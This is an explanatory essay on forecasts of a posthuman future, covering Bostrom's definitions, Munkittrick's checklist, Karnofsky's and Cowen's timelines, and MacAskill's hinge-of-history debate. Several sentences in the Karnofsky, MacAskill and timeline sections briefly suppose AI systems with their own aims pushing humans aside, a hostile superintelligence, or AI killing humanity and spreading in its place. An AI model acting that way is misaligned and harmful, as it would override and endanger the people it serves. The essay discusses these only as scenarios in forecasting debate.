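# The debate over how soon and how radically humans will become posthuman

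## What does "posthuman" mean, and what would count as getting there?

A posthuman is a hypothetical being whose basic capacities far exceed those of any human now alive. Philosophers, forecasters and technologists have argued for decades about whether such beings will ever exist, how soon they might appear, and how strange their world would be. The technologies under discussion include drugs that slow ageing, changes to human genes, brain implants, copying minds onto computers, and artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect profound change within the lifetime of people already born. Others expect it only after centuries, think it impossible, or think life afterwards will look much like life now.

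Many who favour such a change call themselves transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. Transhumanists' usual opponents, the bioconservatives, generally object to using technology to alter human nature. Both positions concern what people ought to do rather than what will happen, so a bioconservative may expect posthumans sooner than a transhumanist does.

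### Posthuman beings and a posthuman condition

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined both a posthuman being and a posthuman state of the world.

The first definition comes from Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. For him, a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. He grants that the three overlap and that other capacities may matter too.

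One capacity is enough, so a person with an ordinary mind and 200 healthy years would qualify. The comparison is always with present-day humans, so if everyone someday had 200 healthy years, everyone would be posthuman, however normal they felt. The definition doesn't put a number on "greatly". For healthspan, Bostrom notes that some people already stay healthy and productive until 70, and says that a posthuman healthspan would have to run well past that. Seventy seems too low a starting point, since the definition refers to the human maximum and some people still work hard at 85.

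The second definition appears in Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, an essay on four broad futures for the species: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau, and posthumanity. A "posthuman condition" there is any state of the world with at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion persons
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of the population with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
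- near-complete control, for most people and most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these

If a person's yearly risk of death (the hazard rate) stayed constant throughout life, their life expectancy would be one divided by that risk. Bostrom notes that someone who kept the mortality of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%. The threshold of a 500-year life expectancy allows a yearly risk of 0.2% at every age. Because the risk for humans climbs steeply as they get older, no medicine that leaves ageing in place could reach that threshold.

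The cognitive criterion is just as far from being met. A standard deviation measures how widely a trait spreads around its average, and on IQ scales it equals 15 points. If ability followed a perfect bell curve, the most able of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. A large share of the population would have to be two standard deviations above that person, at an IQ of roughly 225, which is far beyond what the tests can measure.

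The population threshold is odder, because the human population has already grown by a larger factor than it would need to grow to reach a trillion. A trillion people would be about 120 times as many as now. In a shorter printing of *The Future of Humanity*, also from 2009, Bostrom puts the number of hunter-gatherers at about four million and the population of his own day at over six billion, a rise of some 1,500 times. He says that agriculture and perhaps industry changed the human condition, but he doesn't say that they ended it. Bostrom admits that his thresholds are conventions. "This definition's vagueness and arbitrariness may perhaps be excused", he writes, because the rest of the essay is just as schematic.

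None of this requires any change to human biology. Bostrom wanted a concept for a level of technological or economic development that radically changes how people live, whatever causes the change. People who spent nearly all their waking hours in virtual worlds of their choosing would meet the fourth criterion without any change to their genes or brains. A trillion persons might include digital people, minds that exist as software. Conversely, a single laboratory could produce one posthuman being while the other eight billion people went on as before, which would meet only the definition of a posthuman being.

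### The other posthumanism

In literature and philosophy departments, "posthuman" means something different. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles tells a reader looking at text on a computer screen that "you have already become posthuman". This requires no drug or implant. Her subject is the idea, formed in the Enlightenment, of the human being as a self-contained individual who reasons, chooses freely and owns himself. In an interview (Pötzsch and Hayles, 2014), she describes posthumanism as partly the dismantling of that idea. The reader is posthuman in the sense that thinking now runs through a circuit of person and machine, and the Enlightenment idea no longer fits.

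Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, compares transhumanists with academic posthumanists, who both regard the human as changeable. Transhumanists share the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress and want to carry it further, an approach Ferrando calls "ultra-humanism". Critical posthumanism grew out of postmodern and feminist theory, and its proponents doubt that humans ever deserved the central place humanism gave them.

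Critical posthumanism is therefore a criticism of an idea and involves no forecast, though some critical posthumanists do make forecasts. Hayles told Pötzsch that she did not think a human personality could be downloaded into a computer, and certainly not within 50 years, because human thought depends on a body. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that human evolution would from now on be bound up with the evolution of AI. Someone could accept either claim and reject her criticism of humanism, or the reverse.

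### Human nature

Bostrom's essays, like most of the debate, also use the phrase "human nature". For questions about timing, the most useful sense is simply the traits typical of the species, such as a long childhood, language, a characteristic range of emotions, and a body that ages and dies within about a century. Typical traits allow for exceptions, so a person who never learns to speak is no less human, and language is still part of human nature in this sense.

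Even the thin sense has critics. Farman recounts the charge that Europeans who spoke of a universal human nature used the idea to shut people out: men barred women from politics on the ground that they had less reason, and colonial powers denied full humanity to those they enslaved. Many anthropologists doubt that any single theory of the human covers the variety they find. Some posthumanists go further and deny that humans have an essence at all; *Posthumanism has three basic features*, from Spain's national research council (CSIC), describes people as the product of their relations with other people and things. Bostrom points out in the shorter version of his essay that humans are still evolving, probably unusually fast, because their surroundings have changed so much. Typical human traits are therefore changing even without gene editing.

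The historical charge is a good reason not to use typical traits to decide who deserves rights, but anyone can still ask whether people in 2100 will age as fast as people do now. The claim that humans have no essence matters even less here, because a forecast about typical traits doesn't require one.

### A checklist

Thresholds such as a trillion people are a long way from daily life. Kyle Munkittrick, a writer on bioethics, tried to describe the change from closer to the ground. In an email that Tyler Cowen posted on his economics blog, in Marginal Revolution's *What is transhumanism?* (2009), he named three signs that transhumanism had succeeded. The first was that devices and operations which permanently alter or replace a bodily function become widespread, and his examples included laser eye surgery and implanted defibrillators. Two years later Munkittrick (2011), in *When Will We Be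 Transhuman?*, expanded the three signs to seven:

1. Artificial limbs and organs equal or surpass the originals, and people seriously consider swapping a healthy hand for one.
2. Enhancing the brain is routine, for example with an over-the-counter stimulant at least as strong as modafinil, a prescription drug for wakefulness.
3. Most people have an AI adviser that feeds them information through implants.
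4. The average expected lifespan exceeds 120, and society treats ageing as a disease.
5. People have children deliberately and mostly through assisted reproduction, while global births settle at the replacement rate.
6. The law protects control over one's own body as firmly as it protects free speech.
7. Rights depend on degrees of personhood, so that gorillas and dolphins have the rights of a human toddler.

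Roughly, a condition is met once a few of the people someone deals with on any given day use the technology. Munkittrick says that each of the seven conditions is necessary and that together they are sufficient. He guesses that meeting all seven will take two centuries, with the third and fourth taking the longest.

The list is useful because at least some of it can be checked. But it mixes technologies with laws and attitudes, and several of the laws need no new technology. A dictatorship whose citizens lived to 300 with rebuilt brains would not meet its criteria. Munkittrick describes something closer to the victory of a political programme than to the end of the human condition. Some items also combine developments that have progressed at different speeds. Conversational AI assistants are already commonplace, for example, but hardly anyone receives their advice through an implant.

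Bostrom's list also differs from Munkittrick's in requiring only one of its items to come true rather than all of them. Suppose each item on both lists had an even chance of coming true by some date, independently of the rest. The chance that all seven of Munkittrick's conditions held would be one in 128, under 1%, while the chance that at least one of Bostrom's five specific thresholds had been crossed would be 31 in 32, about 97%. The real items are not independent, since a breakthrough in one field would probably help in others, and each of Bostrom's is much harder to reach than Munkittrick's. Still, two people using different lists could agree about every technology and reach opposite conclusions about whether the posthuman era is likely to come.

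### One world, several verdicts

Suppose the world has ten billion people, most of whom live to 120, and AI systems do most scientific research. Everything else is much as it is today.

Whether its people are posthuman depends on their health, which has not been specified so far. Living to 120 does not in itself exceed the present maximum, since Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122. If the inhabitants spend their last forty years frail, they have long lives but an ordinary healthspan, and they do not qualify. If new treatments keep them working and hiking at 110, they pass Bostrom's starting point by forty years, and it would be hard to deny that this counts as "greatly" exceeding it. The AI systems might qualify too, since the definition does not restrict posthumans to biological beings, although a reader has to be willing to call a program a being. Doing most of the research would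 not be enough to show that the systems qualify, because a million copies of a merely competent researcher could do the same.

The world as a whole misses the specific thresholds for a posthuman condition. Life expectancy is 120 years against a threshold of 500, the population is a hundredth of the required trillion, and suffering and the senses have not changed. The world could meet the cognitive threshold only if its AI systems count as part of the population and far outstrip the best human minds. The last item on the list is open-ended, and one might argue that automated research meets it, being as deep a change as any of the others because so much else follows from it. That seems a weak reading of Bostrom's list, because the other items describe what people are like and how they live, not who does a particular job. But it may be a good reason to think that such a world would soon turn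 into a different one.

This world is not posthuman by Munkittrick's checklist. Even the lifespan condition narrowly fails, because the average has to exceed 120, and his AI condition concerns personal advisers, not laboratories. For Hayles the inhabitants are posthuman, but so is anyone reading at a screen today. Someone who had predicted "a posthuman world by 2070" could claim to have been right, and a critic could just as easily claim the opposite. This is one of the problems with resolving forecasts in this field.

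### Timing and character

How soon change will come and how radical it will be are separate questions. Someone might expect mild change soon, with AI taking over most research by 2040 and lifespans rising slowly past 100, while birth, love and family life stay much the same. Someone else might expect little change until 2600, then a radical shift to a trillion software minds.

People who believe in a "singularity", an extremely abrupt passage into a posthuman condition, usually also believe that it will come within a few decades. Bostrom remarks that "logically, these two contentions are quite distinct", since the passage could be abrupt but a thousand years away, or slow but already under way. He also says that people who doubt a technology will arrive within 50 years should ask themselves whether they think it is impossible or just further off, perhaps 200 or 10,000 years away.

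The answers still constrain each other in one respect, because the date depends on how much change a person is waiting for. If life expectancy climbs steadily, it passes 120 long before it passes 500. Two forecasters could predict the same life expectancies for the next thousand years, yet one could call the transition near because she is thinking of 120 while the other calls it remote because he is thinking of 500. To find out whether they disagree about the future, they would both have to predict a date for the same threshold.

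## What exactly is claimed when people say the future will be weirder and come sooner?

Two writers brought the idea to a wide readership in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century could be the most important in human history. In August the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column about the possibility that the future will be weirder than we think, and come sooner. He credited Karnofsky with raising that possibility.

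### Karnofsky's five points

Karnofsky condensed the series to five points in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*:

1. The long-run future is radically unfamiliar. Enough new technology could produce a civilization that fills the galaxy and lasts for a very long time, and it might be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.
2. That future could arrive much faster than people think, if AI sets off an explosion in productivity.
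3. AI of the necessary kind will probably appear this century.
4. All this sounds too "wild" to take seriously, but there are good reasons to think that we live in a wild time anyway.
5. People alive now could affect enormous numbers of future people if they can work out what would help, and so far they aren't ready.

The speed would come from a hypothetical kind of AI that Karnofsky calls PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. A PASTA system could do whatever human researchers do to advance science and technology, and its owners could run many copies. The copies would produce better technology, which would fund more copies, and the cycle would repeat. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says that progress we would intuitively expect to take 100,000 years could then take ten years, or one.

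*The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series on Cold Takes, gives odds for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a qualitatively unfamiliar future. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He based these odds mainly on estimates of how much computing power such a system might require and when developers could afford it. He added that he could sympathize with someone who put the chance for 2100 as low as one in three or as high as 90%.

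Karnofsky describes the outcome as a world in which "humans as we know them" are no longer the main force in events. This is looser than a posthuman condition, because digital people could have taken the leading role or AI systems with their own aims could have pushed humans aside.

### Cowen's list

Cowen opens *The Future Will Be Weirder Than We Think* by asking whether the future will be slightly weird or "radically unthinkably weird", and whether it is 1,000 years away or 100. The rest of the column, which the South African news site TechCentral reprinted, mostly lists possible causes. Parents will choose among embryos with increasing precision, and because only some will do so, humanity will divide into groups with different genetic histories. Research on ageing may let many people live well past 100 in good health. Neural engineering might let people move objects by thought, as laboratory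 monkeys can already do in a limited way. Someone may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work, or design new forms of biological life.

Cowen also thinks we will probably find definitive evidence of intelligent life on other planets, and he gives at least a 1% chance that aliens have already visited Earth. He grants that none of this is inevitable and that a collapse of civilization would be another very weird future. The column gives no date, but he announced it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Within one hundred years the future is going to get very weird* (2021).

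Karnofsky's forecast depends on AI that can do research. If nobody can build it, he loses his main reason for expecting the distant future soon, though he could still expect it eventually. For Cowen, AI is one of several developments, and the others could happen without it. But he asks readers to imagine most of them arriving within the same few decades, and he never explains why they would coincide. Karnofsky's automated researchers would explain the timing, because they could work on genetics, ageing and the brain at once.

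Evidence of aliens doesn't really belong with the other items. It would make the future weird in Cowen's sense but not posthuman, because people would go on ageing and thinking much as before.

Cowen has since given AI a larger role but remains sceptical that change will be fast. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at the AI company Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said powerful AI would require people to rebuild every human institution. He called the idea that this might take only a year or two "very, very, very wrong". He said Americans needed 40 years to distribute electricity well. He doesn't think AI will take that long, but he said "the human bottlenecks are slow".

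### Three claims in one sentence

"The future will be weirder than we think, and come sooner" combines three claims:

- Radical change will come eventually.
- It will come within decades.
- Most people expect less change than that, or expect it later.

Someone can believe that radical change will come eventually without believing that it will come within decades. Karnofsky describes a "conservative" who agrees that humanity will one day spread through the galaxy but thinks it will take 500 years, or even 100,000. His "skeptic" thinks it will never happen. The claim about what people expect is separate from both claims about timing. If most people already expected posthumans by 2060, the forecast could be right and the title of Cowen's column would still be wrong. Cowen presents no evidence of what people expect, beyond implying that his readers picture nicer suburbs, better pay and new social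 media.

Critics don't always make clear which claim they reject. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Futurists have their heads in the clouds*, quotes Cowen's column as an example of bad forecasting. He advises forecasters to assume that human nature hardly changes, since Cicero, brought to the present, would soon understand most of our arguments. Yet Hoel's own predictions for 2050 include a growing city on Mars and, for the very rich, possibly decades of extra healthy life. He mainly disputes the claim about speed. The comparison with Cicero is weak evidence about what will happen eventually, because for nearly all of the last 2,000 years nobody could alter genes or brains directly.

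### Four families of futures

The best-known argument that radical change will come eventually is in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*. He argues by elimination from his four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. If neither recurrent collapse nor a plateau is likely to last, humanity will sooner or later die out or become posthuman.

He uses "extinction" to mean dying out without successors. If our descendants become something new, he counts that as posthumanity. He reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, but warns that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

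Recurrent collapse would mean that a worldwide civilization falls, recovers and falls again without end. Every collapse in history has been local, with other societies carrying on. For the cycle to continue forever, its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that had studied the earlier failures, without ever killing off the species. Bostrom thinks that such a finely balanced cycle would eventually end, either in extinction or with a civilization that avoids collapse.

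A plateau could begin now or at some higher level of technology. Bostrom dismisses the first possibility because it would require several long trends to halt suddenly. He calculated in 2007 that if economic growth continued at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050. That implies growth of about 4.5% a year. Actual growth has been slower, but it has continued. The more serious possibility is that technology keeps improving for some time and then levels off before anyone becomes posthuman.

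Against this, Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if people don't effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which corner fills first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

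The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to ever develop, or people might continue research in general without ever developing one particular technology. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, which it might not. Bostrom points out that having a capability is not the same as using it, which matters because his definition of a posthuman condition is mostly about how people actually live. If a society had a drug that let people live 500 years but nobody took it, that society would not meet the lifespan threshold.

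### Why would development stop?

Bostrom considers three explanations for a plateau and finds all of them weak.

Bostrom says that the laws of physics appear to allow a posthuman condition, and refers readers to books by Eric Drexler, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and to a text of his own. All of these writers already believed in such technology, so the list is weak evidence. A better reason to think it possible is that his definition requires only one of several changes, so a sceptic would have to show that each of them is impossible. For AI, Karnofsky points to the brain, a small object made of inexpensive materials that already does science. It would be odd if nothing else could. There is no such example for long life, since no human has lived anywhere near 500 years.

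Alternatively, becoming posthuman might be possible but too difficult. Bostrom replies that if every step is feasible, having many steps only makes the process longer. A permanent obstacle would have to be a task that can't be broken into steps, such as building a hugely complex system that fails if any part is wrong and can't be tested piece by piece. The sociologist Charles Perrow has argued that safety features can make complex systems fail in new ways, and others have suspected a similar barrier in software. But the barrier would have to block every route, from biotechnology to AI, which Bostrom finds unlikely.

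Bostrom is probably right about separate barriers, but a shared one would be more troubling, because all the routes depend on the same supply of researchers, money and political order. If each advance cost more than the last and the world economy stopped growing, progress might slow in every field at once. Bostrom considers a limit on how complex societies can become, and answers that it isn't clear that posthuman technology would require much more complexity than we have now. That seems fair, but it doesn't rule out such a limit.

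Or some mixture of laws, attitudes and institutions could block further development, whether or not anyone planned it. Bostrom asks how enough unwillingness would arise, how a ban could reach every country and underground laboratory, and how it could last for tens of thousands of years. People might instead develop the technology and leave it unused, but this faces similar problems. One willing group with enough computers might create a trillion digital people regardless of what everyone else wanted.

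Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) later reached a similar view of the plateau in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They sort futures into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They judge the status quo unlikely to last into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes, and add that genetic drift alone would probably turn our descendants into another species. Two of the fourteen authors worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also admit that "status quo" is a fuzzy term, and that people could dispute whether today's civilization continues that of 1,000 years ago, or even of 20 or 30 years ago. It is easier to show that radical change will come if smaller changes count as radical.

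### The arithmetic of "eventually"

Bostrom's case against a lasting plateau is partly mathematical. It uses a hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance that humanity leaves the human condition in a given century if it is still in that condition when the century begins. If *h* never changes, the chance of still being in the human condition after *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

Even a small constant risk eventually makes the end of the human condition almost certain. Nobody has measured the real risk, but suppose it were 5% per century. The chance that the human condition lasts 1,000 years would then be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that it lasts 10,000 years would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

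Suppose instead that the risk halves every century, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. All those risks add up to only 10%, so the chance that the human condition lasts forever is about 90%, whereas it would be zero if the risk stayed at 5% per century.

In an intermediate case, the risk falls more slowly: 5% in the first century, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third, and so on.

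| Risk of leaving the human condition | Still in it after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every century | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 5% divided by the number of the century | 86% | 77% | 0% |
| 5%, halving every century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In general, the human condition is certain to end if the risks for all future centuries add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, and no single century brings certain change, it might last forever. As Bostrom puts it, a pattern will eventually be broken unless the chance of a break falls to zero fast enough. But "eventually" can mean a very long time, as in the middle row, where the end is certain but the chance that it has happened doesn't reach one half for about 56 million years.

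Humanity could also stop being human by going extinct rather than becoming posthuman. If the 5% consists of a 3% chance of becoming posthuman and a 2% chance of dying out, then 60% of futures end in posthumanity and 40% in extinction. Leslie's estimate of a 30% chance of extinction over five centuries works out at nearly 7% per century. If the chance of becoming posthuman were 5% per century, extinction would be the likelier end, at about 58%. The arithmetic therefore supports a claim about posthumanity or extinction, and judging the balance between them requires separate evidence.

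### What could make the risk fall?

One reason for the risk to fall over time is that a long wait would suggest the problem is harder than it looked. Karnofsky's odds follow this pattern. He gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in the roughly 40 years to 2060, and a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2100. These odds imply that if it hasn't arrived by 2060, it has only a one-in-three chance of arriving in the next 40 years.

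In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the general tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. He shows that this tendency arises even when the hazard rate is constant, if we are unsure how large the rate is, though many people think it requires a falling rate.

Suppose the risk of leaving the human condition is either 5% or 0.1% per century, and both are equally likely. Applying the average rate of 2.55% gives a chance of under 8% that humanity is still in the human condition after 10,000 years. The correct figure is about 46%, because there is a 50% chance that the low rate is true, and under that rate the chance of remaining human is 90%. Anyone still human then could be over 99% sure that the low rate was the real one.

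If every rate under consideration is constant and above zero, the human condition will eventually end, though uncertainty about the rate means this could take a very long time. It lasts forever only if the true rate is zero or falls fast enough. So someone who thinks extinction is avoidable and sees a 20% chance that posthumanity is impossible should accept roughly a 20% chance that the human condition never ends.

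Governments might also deliberately reduce the risk through a global ban on the relevant research. A ban would have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years only if its chance of failing were no more than about 0.7% per century, and no government has come near that record. To have a chance of lasting forever, its risk of failing would have to fall quickly over time. This is conceivable if each generation of rulers inherits better tools for watching and controlling people. Bostrom says that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might preserve the status quo, and that this makes the plateau somewhat more durable than the cycle of collapses.

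Bostrom replies that the means of enforcement might themselves end the human condition. If a regime used mind-control technology on the whole world to remove the desire for research, its subjects would arguably be posthuman already. This argument is persuasive for mind control but weaker for surveillance. Generations of people could live under permanent surveillance, still falling in love, raising children and growing old at 80, without crossing any of his five specific thresholds. To call them posthuman, he would have to use the open-ended last item on his list. For readers who find that too generous, a permanent police state is one of the more credible ways that radical change might never come.

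## Is it suspicious to think the change falls in our own time?

Human beings have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if nothing wipes them out, they or their successors could exist for millions more. Anyone who expects the transition to a posthuman condition within the next hundred years is picking their own century out of all of these, which looks like a suspicious coincidence. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, says this worry was probably the main reason he spent years doubting the claims he now defends.

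### The hinge of history

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill turned the suspicion into an argument about probability, first in a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and then in a book chapter. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought we live during it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that Parfit was probably wrong. He disputes the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilization that will have an astronomical number of members. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, rather than investing it for later.

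He begins with a prior, the probability a person assigns before looking at the evidence. He sets it using the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a billion people lived in each century for the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable, there would be 10,000 trillion people to come. If they also settled one in every thousand stars in the galaxy, with as many people around each, there would be a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in 100 million.

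A low prior isn't enough to reject the hinge claim. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who have just dealt the cards are right to believe the order they see. But MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely, like dealing a whole deck in perfect order. Someone who did that should suspect that nobody had shuffled the cards, and someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment ever should suspect their own reasoning. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged the ruler of Qin to crush his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty lasted only fifteen years.

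MacAskill measures the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a factor of more than ten million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments about AI and extinction are informal, so MacAskill can't see how they could provide a factor in the millions.

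In the 2019 post he tried to estimate how much they should count. He supposed that people at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and that people at other times would have a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing signs. Seeing such signs would then multiply the odds of being at the hinge by 100. His final probability that this is the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

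These arguments are about how influential our century is, and only indirectly about when a posthuman world will arrive. If one arrived in 2080 but no one now alive could affect how it turned out, our century would contain the transition without being especially influential. The transition would make our century especially influential if the first superhuman AI fixed the values of whoever controlled it for all later history, as Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have suggested might happen. The people who deal with the first such system would then be at the hinge of history. MacAskill says that anyone who can't believe the hinge claim has to reject this scenario too.

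### Replies to MacAskill

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill gets such a low prior only by building a vast future into the claim. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior for being among the million most influential should be the average of 1/*N* over all the possibilities, since nobody knows *N*. That average can be far larger than one divided by the average *N*. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

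MacAskill had already accepted the mathematical point. In March 2020 he added a note to his post saying that he had stated the prior wrongly and had meant to assess the combined claim that our century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. Mogensen is right that Parfit's claim was different. But the correction gives little support to people who expect posthumans soon, because the 1 in 77,000 comes entirely from futures in which humanity dies out almost at once.

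MacAskill also argues that influence has grown because knowledge has grown, so it will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future. Our descendants may think the same of us. Mogensen replies that most of this evidence contrasts us with everyone earlier, and little of it shows that influence was rising before our time. By MacAskill's own method, it should be improbable that we are the most influential generation so far. The argument hardly matters for the date of the transition, since growing knowledge would tend to bring the transition closer.

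### The time of perils

Some people think our time is special because it is unusually dangerous. In their view, technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but the danger will fall to a low level if we get through the next few centuries. They call this period the "time of perils", a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines how much depends on that fall. He starts with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like ours, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, because at a higher risk the cut saves more lives now but there is less future to save.

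A high risk makes our century enormously important only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during this "time of perils" and 0.1% afterwards. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if they last fifty. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the value in the two-century case falls from 16 centuries to 1.6.

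Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. MacAskill points out that settling other planets, a popular reason to expect the risk to fall, would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

Someone who rejects the hypothesis and thinks the risk of extinction is high and permanent can expect posthumans soon or never, but can hardly expect them in the distant future. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only a one-in-three chance of lasting 500 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If the chance of becoming posthuman were also constant, then in most of the futures where humans became posthuman, they would do so within about three centuries.

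### A timeline of the galaxy

Karnofsky answers the charge of coincidence by arguing that every view of humanity's future is "wild", including his critics' views. He imagines a timeline of the galaxy from its beginning to the point where our descendants, biological or digital, have settled all of it. At the speed of a fast spacecraft that already exists, reaching the galaxy's edge would take about 1.4 billion years, which he thinks is probably a large overestimate. He thinks the technology to settle the galaxy could arrive by 2100.

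If the change took 500 years or even 100,000, as his conservative expects, the timeline would look the same. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide that covers 15 billion years, each pixel stands for 15 million years, so 100,000 years takes up less than a hundredth of a pixel. The conservative also has to believe that we live at the very beginning of the galaxy's settlement, among a tiny fraction of all the people who will ever exist.

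The only way to avoid that conclusion is to side with the skeptic. Karnofsky lists reasons the galaxy might never be settled from Earth. Settling other planets may be impossible, or people may choose not to do it or stop one another from trying. Settlements may fail to last. Humanity may die out, though if AI killed us, the AI might spread through the galaxy in our place. Another species may get there first, or may already be here and hiding. We may be living in a simulation. He thinks these possibilities together are more than 50% likely, so he expects that nobody from Earth will fill the galaxy. But he doesn't accept that they add up to near certainty, because this would take extreme confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of all future people, or extinction.

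### An empty galaxy

Karnofsky also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the vast number of stars where intelligent life might have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. He says space travel looks feasible but the galaxy looks empty, and he thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. In his view, our situation would seem ordinary if we lived in a crowded galaxy or if space travel looked hopeless.

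He relies for this on Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilization remains detectable. They tend to use a single best guess for each. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show why this misleads. Suppose nine factors determine the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

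When Sandberg and colleagues recombined other researchers' published guesses for the real factors, they found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Using their own estimates of the uncertainty, and accounting for our having seen nobody, they put the chance at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe. Those ranges depend heavily on their uncertainty about the origin of life, which spans 200 orders of magnitude, but even a 30% chance is enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

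If intelligent life is rare, the hardest steps towards a galactic civilization are probably behind us, and the lack of any sign of aliens gives us no reason to think that something destroys civilizations at our stage. Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would change his view a great deal, since whatever had stopped the aliens from spreading would probably stop us too. Cowen, by contrast, listed the discovery of aliens among his reasons to expect a weirder future.

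### Our era or our century?

Karnofsky rebuts the claim that we couldn't possibly be living near the start of something so large, but his case that it should start by 2100 is much weaker. His chart covers billions of years, so the difference between 100 years and 100,000 is too small to see on it, but that difference matters a great deal to people making plans now. He concedes that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation".

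Suppose Karnofsky has persuaded someone that the transition will come within 100,000 years. If every century in that span is equally likely, ours has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is far higher than the 1 in 150 million chance for a century picked at random from 15 billion years. But Karnofsky gives transformative AI a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2100, and he needs his separate arguments about AI to get from 1 in 1,000 to that figure.

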